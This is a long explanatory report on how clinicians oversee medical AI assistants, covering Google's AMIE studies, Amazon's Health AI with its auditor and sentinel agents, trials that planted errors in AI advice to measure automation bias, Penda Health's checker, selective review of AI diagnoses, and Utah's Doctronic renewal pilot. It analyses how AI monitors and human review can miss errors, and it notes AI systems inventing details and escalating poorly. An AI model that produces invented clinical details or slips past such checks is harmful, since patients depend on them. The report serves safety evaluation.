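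The independent raters scored the notes before and after editing. Editing improved the quality of AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. If improvements and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Edits improved the diagnosis more often when a clinician had taken the history, in 12 cases for the early-career physicians and 10 for the other group. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this may partly be regression to the mean, since AMIE's assessments started out better and had more room to get worse.

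After reviewers edited the plans, AMIE's recommendations for tests tended to get worse and its recommendations for follow-up got better. The raters thought reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases.

Physician approval may still be useful even though it did not improve every case. Average quality ratings barely reflect rare, dangerous mistakes, and preventing one could outweigh making many notes slightly worse. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or recalled incorrectly. But the researchers did not plant serious errors in the notes, so they could not measure how often automation bias would lead a reviewer to approve one.

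The review screen also allowed physicians only to send the message or request another consultation, but some wanted to call the patient, schedule a test or arrange emergency care. These limits might explain a few of the poor decisions. More training could also improve the physicians' decisions, since they had only general instructions.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE spoke to real patients before urgent appointments at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The study used a different version of the system, in which a single agent moved through five phases of the conversation and had no rule against discussing diagnoses. At the end, AMIE told patients in tentative terms what might be wrong and, if they asked, suggested next steps to discuss with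 their clinician. It also wrote a management plan, which the researchers kept from patients and clinicians.

Because patients received possible diagnoses before any clinician had approved them, a physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
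- the interaction with AMIE caused the patient significant distress;
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to end the session.

After each chat, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient then saw a different clinician, who was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand.

Of 114 patients who started, 100 completed a chat, and 98 of those attended their appointment. The supervising physicians never stopped a chat under the four rules. In their March preprint, Brodeur and colleagues reported that supervisors commented in three chats. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot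 took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version published in October, reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The rate also applies only to a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. Nobody in the study was sent to emergency care, so the study provides no evidence on whether AMIE would recognise a patient who needed it.

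The two comments about emergencies did not count as stops, but they are also a reason for caution, because questions about emergencies matter most when no physician is watching. The supervisors dealt with each problem before the patient left the call, so the study cannot show what would have happened without supervision.

AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. Three internists set the final diagnosis from each patient's records eight weeks after the visit, which is a better reference than an exam answer, but in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis. The treating clinician had sometimes read AMIE's list before making a diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the answer it was judged against. This could explain why AMIE was somewhat more accurate in the 52 unconfirmed cases, though those cases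 may also have been simpler.

Physicians rated the diagnoses and plans without knowing whether they came from AMIE or the clinicians. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript. The study, with 98 patients, could also have been too small to detect a real difference in safety.

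AMIE's information did not always reach the clinician making the decision. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of them they reported not having had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. When they had read it, they found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. The researchers had to email the transcripts, so a system connected to the medical record would probably do better. Still, giving clinicians the final decision is a weak safeguard against missed warnings in a patient's history if they never see that history.

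*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), emphasises a benefit that some clinicians described in interviews. But every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group with ordinary appointments. Alphabet funded this study too, although many authors work for the hospital.

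AMIE's other recent tests were simulations. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that AMIE's plans over several visits were at least roughly as good as those of primary care physicians. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) tests AMIE with patient actors over live video instead of text, using newer Gemini models. A larger trial with a comparison group would give better evidence on whether AMIE makes care safer.

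### Amazon's Health AI

Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in January that Health AI was available to members of One Medical, Amazon's primary care company. In March, Amazon began offering it on its main website and app, aiming to reach all US customers. Users don't need a One Medical or Amazon Prime membership.

Health AI can explain test results, discuss symptoms and book appointments. If the user gives permission, it draws on their medical records, including their medicines. Amazon describes a team with four kinds of agents:

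- A core agent talks to the patient.
- Workflow agents, which Amazon calls sub-agents, handle specific tasks.
- Auditor agents review conversations in real time.
- Sentinel agents watch over the system as a whole and can escalate cases to human clinicians.

When a patient asks to renew a prescription, Health AI sends the request to a One Medical clinician. If the clinician approves it, the patient can fill it at Amazon Pharmacy or another pharmacy. Amazon says Health AI is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment without the support of a care provider". This distinction also matters under medical device law.

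The limit still allows Health AI to give specific advice. Amazon's example questions include what to do about congestion and a sore throat, and which allergy medicines are safe with the user's current prescriptions. Health AI can answer the allergy question directly, but under the rule for supervised AMIE, the answer would probably count as individual advice, which a physician would have to approve first.

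The 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin could therefore ask which cold remedy she can safely take and get an answer that no clinician has seen. The clinician who handles renewals would not see her question either, because it involves no prescription. If she had not shared her records and forgot to mention warfarin, the answer might be wrong for her.

Amazon offers much weaker evidence of safety than Google does. The company says that its clinical team tested Health AI on a wide range of synthetic conversations about clinical safety, emergencies and compliance, and that it required the system to perform at least as well as clinicians on safety-critical decisions before launch. Its announcement does not give the number of conversations, the error rates or the clinicians' scores, or explain how the team decided which answers were right. The Next Web (2026) repeats the announcement's description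 of the tests and agents, so it is not independent confirmation.

Synthetic conversations are useful for testing responses to rare emergencies, which might never occur during a small clinic study. But they can be easier to handle than real ones. Basu and colleagues found that language models missed far more hazards in real messages than in scripted cases. Amazon would need to publish results from real conversations to show that Health AI does not have a similar gap.

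Amazon's description suggests that auditor agents review all conversations, while clinicians see only those that the system escalates or that patients bring to them. Amazon does not say what share of conversations clinicians see, how often the auditors miss a dangerous answer, or whether the auditors can block one before the patient reads it, as AMIE's guardrail agent can. Health AI can use different models for different tasks, but Amazon does not say whether the auditors run on a different model from the core agent.

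Amazon trains Health AI's models on patterns from patients' conversations, without directly identifying details, so results from before the launch may not describe the current version. No independent evaluation of Health AI appears to have been published.

Amazon has also given AI agents more work in Connect Health, a separate product for clinics. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that since November Connect Health can manage routine phone calls from patients on its own, including prescription requests. This expansion is not evidence about Health AI's safety, but a clinic using both products would have to check how requests pass from one to the other.

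### Approving every case or escalating some

The difference between these systems is clearest from what reaches the patient before a clinician has approved it.

| | Without a clinician's approval | Only through a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised AMIE | Questions and a summary of the patient's own answers | Diagnosis and all individual advice |
| AMIE in the clinic | Possible diagnoses and next steps to discuss, with a physician watching | Treatment |
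| Health AI | Explanations of symptoms, test results and medicines | Prescription renewals and treatment |

Health AI therefore combines both approaches, requiring approval for every prescription renewal but relying on escalation for its advice. Other services involve clinicians differently. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat assistant from the French company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and passes those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

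When clinicians approve every case, the system does not have to recognise its own mistakes. The main drawback is the time this takes clinicians. In the Boston clinic, a physician had to be present for the whole chat, in addition to the clinician who later saw the patient. Supervised AMIE takes less of the physician's time because the physician reviews the case afterwards, but the patient then has to wait. Read literally, the rule against individual advice would delay even a recommendation to go to an emergency department. A real service would need an exception for emergencies, which would be a form of escalation.

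A calculation can show how well escalation must work to be as safe as approval. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 conversations contain a serious mistake and that an auditor agent raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 950.

| | Conversations a clinician reads | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case; clinicians catch 70% of mistakes | 1,000 | 15 |
| Auditor flags 80% of mistakes; clinicians catch 70% of those | 135 | 22 |
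| Auditor flags 80%; clinicians catch 90% of those | 135 | 14 |
| Auditor flags 40%; clinicians catch 90% of those | 115 | 32 |

Escalation lets fewer mistakes through than universal approval only if the share of mistakes the auditor flags, multiplied by the share of flagged mistakes clinicians catch, is greater than the share clinicians would catch by reading every case. Since the auditor will miss some mistakes, clinicians have to catch a larger share of the flagged ones than they would under universal approval. That is plausible, because they would read about an eighth as many cases, each with a warning attached. But if the auditor misses most of the mistakes, as in the last row, careful clinicians cannot make up for it.

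The choice of what triggers a handoff to a clinician is therefore critical. Amazon says that Health AI directs the patient to a human clinician when it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. That may not be enough, because Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence in its working diagnoses during clinic conversations was not associated with accuracy, and neither was the spread of probability across the candidate diagnoses. AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on, whether or not it was right. Health AI may use a better measure of uncertainty, but Amazon has not published one.

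Escalation can also fail after Health AI correctly tells a patient to contact a clinician, because the patient still has to do so. Eligible Prime members get up to five free consultations by message for more than 30 common conditions, but otherwise a single visit costs $29, and some patients will put it off. A measure of the service's safety should include how many patients reached a clinician, and how quickly, as well as how many were advised to.

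A service that escalates only selected cases also collects less information about its own failures. Each correction leaves a record when physicians approve every case, but if they see only flagged conversations, a mistake that the auditor missed may never be discovered. Amazon could address this by having clinicians review a random sample of the conversations that nobody escalated. For the riskiest subjects, finding no dangerous answers in a sample of a few hundred would not be enough, because even a rate below 1% could mean thousands of them across millions of conversations.

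Services could also require a clinician's approval based on the patient rather than on a model's uncertainty. For example, an ordinary program could send a clinician every conversation in which a patient who takes a blood thinner reports a new illness or asks about another medicine. If the woman's record listed warfarin, this rule would catch her question about cold remedies even if the core agent and the auditor both assigned high confidence to the wrong answer.

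## Whether clinicians catch the assistant's mistakes

Whether a clinician approves every case or sees only those escalated to them, they have to notice when the assistant is wrong. In trials so far, planting mistakes in the AI's advice made doctors perform considerably worse, even after they had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically.

### Trials with planted mistakes

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received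 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each response came from. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and for the leading diagnosis alone it was 18.3 points. If these averages cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

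The physicians had better conditions than most reviewers would, with recent training, 12.5 minutes per case, and no obligation to read the AI's answer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the average across all participants.

Every participant in the trial had taken the 20-hour training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it did not remove the problem. The trial also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

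Experience gives clinicians some protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

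Explanations from the AI seem to do little to help clinicians catch its mistakes. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations, but AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Those explanations were visual, so the result may not apply to a language model's written reasoning. However, Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which language models' explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

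A warning based on other models' assessments worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average assessment of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

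This suggests that a cross-check can help a person reject bad advice, which is encouraging for role-split teams. But the planted errors probably made the traffic light look more effective than it would be with real ones, since the checking models would be more likely to share the assistant's own mistakes than those the researchers had inserted.

All the trials described so far used prepared cases, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static text or structured tasks. Doctors may be more careful when a real patient could be harmed, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

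### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

A doctor who forms an opinion before reading the AI's answer might be harder to mislead. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) studied 70 US physicians using a customised version of GPT-4. The AI analysed the case first in one group, and the physician did so first in the other. The system could then show the two opinions side by side, mark where they differed and criticise both.

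Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first, while the AI alone averaged 87%. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688).

These results do not show which order is safer. Nobody planted errors, and the AI usually did better than an unaided physician, so following it was usually the right choice. Among physicians who had answered first, consulting the AI raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, or about 8% of cases. Everett and colleagues had reminded every participant that the system's output could contain errors.

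The order also affected the AI. When physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The model was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's, but it often didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI's agreement with a physician who went first is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

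*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how clinicians' notes affect models' diagnoses, using 61 published cases and eight models in 21 configurations. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

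The notes also proposed harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death. When Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs, the figure fell to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also reduced the copying.

A simpler protection is to run the model on the patient's record before adding the clinician's opinion to the prompt, and to withhold the model's answer until the clinician has written their own.

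Some doctors question whether a human check is worthwhile. Medical Economics describes evidence that when AI alone did better than humans, adding a human reviewer significantly lowered the AI's performance. Part of the explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a JAMA article that also raises the possibility that AI alone could outperform physicians working with AI.

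This is a serious objection to assuming that review always helps, but it is weaker where the clinician can find out something the AI doesn't know. For example, a doctor who phones the 74-year-old woman with the cough, rather than only rereading the assistant's summary, can hear whether she is breathless and ask which tablets she takes.

### Penda Health: an AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides and the AI looks for errors. AI Consult is a single advisory checker running on GPT-4o, not a team of agents. Its users are clinical officers, who complete three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Whenever an officer finishes one part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another, AI Consult checks what the officer has written and responds with one of three signals:

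- A green tick means that it has no concerns.
- A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a safety-critical concern. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, but may leave the decision as it is.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. With an earlier version, officers had to request feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

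Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half the officers at each clinic access to AI Consult. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had it. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. These levels are rough because physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappas of 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

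The tool achieved little until Penda persuaded its staff to use it. In the first month, officers had introductory training but no coaching, and the reductions were 6.4% for diagnosis and 4.3% for treatment, neither statistically significant. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last check of some part of the visit was still red. The software ran silently for officers without the tool, and the rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then appointed experienced users as champions, coached officers individually, and showed them their own rates and how they ranked. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

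An officer who relied on a green tick would miss many errors. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final diagnosis check was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the final treatment check was green.

Fewer errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that followed patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that the tool had little room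 to improve the result. It may still matter a great deal to a few people. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits it with helping her detect an infant's heart defect.

In the trial, an expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and officers' responses to them. It rated 91.8% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the responses unjustified, and at least 634 of those concerned advice it had rated safe.

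The physicians in Pakistan did worse because of bad advice, whereas the officers in Nairobi and the American physicians in the ARISE trial often did not follow good advice. Telling clinicians to trust AI either more or less would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other.

### How many cases one clinician can review

Penda's clinics receive more than 1,000 visits a day, and the median consultation in the later trial took 11 minutes. If a telemedicine service has 1,000 cases a day and each reviewer spends seven hours (420 minutes) a day reviewing them, the number of reviewers it needs is 1,000 times the minutes per case, divided by 420.

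| Time per case | Total reviewing time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8.3 hours | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 12 |
| 12.5 minutes, as in the Pakistani trial | 208 hours | 30 |

If the service employs only two reviewers, each case gets 50 seconds. In that time, a doctor could read a summary of the woman's cough and the proposed prescription, but probably not the whole conversation in which she mentioned a tablet for her heartbeat. The service could still truthfully say that a doctor approves every case.

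A service that can't hire more reviewers has to give each case less time or leave some cases unreviewed.

### Reviewing only the doubtful half

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which cases to leave unreviewed. The study was registered retrospectively in November 2026. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and reaches a diagnosis. The system then asks the same model, without showing it the diagnosis or the reasoning, whether the findings alone are enough to support a diagnosis.

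The model answers on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software reads the model's probability for each level and corrects for any bias the model shows towards particular levels when given no patient information. It then averages the levels into a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts the highest-scoring half of cases and sends the rest to clinicians.

The results varied greatly between three sets of cases. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

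| Cases | Model's accuracy on all cases | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses sent to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 84.0% | 3 of 276 | 85 of 275 |
| Acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 10 of 300 | 101 of 299 |
| Mixed specialties | 48.2% | 61 of 137 | 81 of 137 |

For the common acute conditions, having clinicians review only the doubtful cases looks worthwhile. Suppose they would catch 70% of the errors if they reviewed every case. If they reviewed only the doubtful half, they would have to catch 72.5% of the errors they saw to do equally well overall, and they would have twice as long for each case. For abdominal pain they would have to catch 77%. For the mixed specialties, even catching every error they saw would not be enough, because the system accepts too many wrong diagnoses without showing them to clinicians.

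Qiu and colleagues therefore have a hospital first test the method on a sample of its own cases. The system may accept cases only if the hospital can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are correct. If the method fails this test, the system runs each consultation five times and accepts the cases with the most consistent answers. In the abdominal pain cases, this cut the number of wrong diagnoses accepted from 10 to about 3. If the repeated runs also fail the test, every case goes to a clinician. That happened in all the simulated tests on mixed specialties, even with the target relaxed to 90%. Using a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raised accuracy in the accepted half from 55% to 86%, which was still too low.

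A hospital can meet the 95% target and still miss many errors. At 1,000 cases a day, the system could accept 25 wrong diagnoses daily within that target. The target also counts a missed emergency the same as a harmless mix-up.

The score also can't detect a wrong conclusion drawn from good evidence, because it doesn't take the diagnosis into account. In one run, the model diagnosed biliary colic, which is gallstone pain without inflammation, in a patient whose gallbladder was inflamed. The findings had a high score of 0.853, so the system accepted the case. The model got the diagnosis right in the other four runs.

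Qiu and colleagues scored only the diagnosis, not the treatment. If the woman on warfarin had clear evidence of pneumonia, her case, including the clarithromycin, could pass without review. The study was also retrospective and did not measure clinicians' time, so the saving in review work is an estimate.

### What final authority requires

A service that gives clinicians final authority has to measure how long a careful review takes and set caseloads that leave time for it. When demand exceeds those caseloads, the service should let patients wait or send them to other clinics, because otherwise it will be shortening every review without telling anyone.

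The reviewer also needs the source evidence, such as the conversation, the medication list and the test results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, so linking each statement in the summary to the patient's own words should help. Qiu and colleagues would go further and hide the model's diagnosis and reasoning from reviewers by default. This protects the reviewer's independence but takes longer, because the reviewer has to work out the diagnosis from scratch. A workable compromise might be to show the AI's opinion after the reviewer has recorded a first impression, though no trial described here has tested that order with planted errors.

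The assistant should show the doctor when its agents disagree. If the diagnosis agent proposes clarithromycin and the pharmacy agent objects, the doctor should see the objection and the reason for it, even if the orchestrator has already resolved the disagreement. A merged recommendation would hide the best available sign that the case needs attention.

Clinicians must also be able to refuse advice without being penalised. Penda's officers could leave a decision unchanged after a red alert, but Penda ranked them by how often they did so. The ranking probably helped patients overall, because most alerts were sound, but it also gave officers a reason to accept the unsafe 4%. Having experts judge a sample of acceptances and refusals, as the panel in the later trial did, would reward good judgement rather than agreement.

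A service should measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the review queue, with software that blocks any resulting order before it reaches a patient. The assistant's past mistakes would make better tests than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. The planted errors should also be rare. The trials put errors in half the cases, which gives an alert doctor reason to be suspicious, but a reviewer who has just approved a hundred sound recommendations may be less watchful.

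The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 28 of 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. If they catch 210 of 300, the range narrows to about 65% to 75%. Separate results for wrong doses, under-triage and omissions, such as a missing INR test, would show which kinds of error reviewers need help catching. The queue should also include recommendations that experts have confirmed as sound, to measure how often clinicians reject good advice.

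## Utah's pilots: from physician approval to automatic prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later, the AI is meant to issue renewals itself, with physicians reviewing them all afterwards and eventually only a sample. A second pilot, which began in October, follows a similar plan for new acne prescriptions. In both, the state has to decide how much evidence it needs before it stops requiring physicians to approve prescriptions in advance.

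### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic, which runs the renewal service, also offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. A renewal costs $4, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft.

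The Office can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test AI products. In Doctronic's case, the state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for letting an AI authorise renewals. It makes the same promise to physicians whose only role in a renewal is to be named as the prescriber, so in the later phases a physician's name on a renewal will not mean that a physician reviewed it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

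The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood-pressure medicines, antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers. It excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. Doctronic can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

Warfarin is not on the list, so the 74-year-old woman with the cough could not renew hers. But she could renew naproxen, a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer blood thinners that many people with an irregular heartbeat take instead of warfarin.

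A request goes through five steps:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. Doctronic queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician.
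4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

The Surescripts query addresses a weakness of the prescription checker tested in Shanghai, which did not have access to the patient's earlier medicines. If the woman asked for naproxen and forgot to mention warfarin, the interaction check could still detect it, provided that the check uses her prescription history as well as her answers.

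Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Each renewal is marked as coming from an AI, so pharmacists can query it, and they can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Pharmacists are probably the most independent checkers in the design, because they have separate training, a different employer and the pharmacy's own records. But the agreement does not require Doctronic to send them the patient's answers, so they may have little to check besides the drug and dose.

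The doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic relies on patients to tell their doctors, although it sends renewals to Surescripts, where a connected clinic can find them. A doctor who had planned to stop the drug at the next visit might not learn that the patient had another 90 days' supply.

### A team of agents, and a study of 500 visits

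Doctronic calls its software a "multi-agent AI system" in its proposal to the state, and the same phrase appears in the company description in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Neither document lists the agents or explains how they divide the work. The proposal describes one assistant that questions the patient, a set of database and identity checks, and a monitoring system in which a language model reviews every conversation. This separates some roles, but it is far from a documented team of triage, diagnosis and pharmacy agents, so the pilot's results are better evidence about phased review than about splitting roles among agents.

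Doctronic supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, whose authors include both company founders. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. When the pilot launched, Deseret News (2026) reported the treatment figure as a 99% match with physicians.

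The AI and the clinician disagreed about the diagnosis in about 95 visits, but their plans differed in only four, so the plans must have aligned in at least 90 or so visits where the diagnoses did not. This can happen when two illnesses need the same treatment, as many coughs and colds do, or when the definition of an aligned plan is loose. In either case, the 99.2% agreement on plans is a poor measure of the AI's judgement. Experts who reviewed the visits with different diagnoses preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of them.

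The study's task also differed from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care involves diagnosing a new illness, while a renewal depends on whether a long-term treatment is still right. A study of past renewals would have been more relevant.

### Three phases, and what the first 250 counts

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement as more patients use the service.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
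|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases every quarter |

Sources differ on whether "the first 250" refers to patients or prescriptions. The agreement refers to patients, as do summaries of it in Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) and by Healthesystems. But a state spokesperson told MedPage Today, in an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), that physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions "of each medication class". MedBound Times gives the same count.

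The signed text is the best guide to what Doctronic originally agreed to, which was 250 patients. But the state can change the plan in writing, so the spokesperson may have been describing a stricter rule adopted later. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so counting 250 for each class would mean up to 2,250 prescriptions. Counting by class would also be safer, because blood thinners and related drugs make up only five of the 192 entries. With only 250 patients in total, very few might take them, and the AI could finish phase one almost untested on some of the most dangerous drugs on its list.

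Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case. The state also told its medical board in April that clinicians would review prescriptions soon after they were issued. The 10% figure probably applies to phase three.

A more serious gap is that the agreement sets no numerical standard for moving from one phase to the next. It requires Doctronic to measure, for example, how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate.

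Phase three could easily miss a rare but dangerous fault. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and five of them are dangerous. If physicians review a random 10% of the renewals, the chance that they see at least one of the five is about 41%, and if they review 5%, it is about 23%. Reviewing every blood-thinner renewal and a smaller share of vitamin renewals would be a better use of the same physicians' time.

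### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new blood tests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

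| AI's decision | Physician's judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Thought it overly cautious | 87 |

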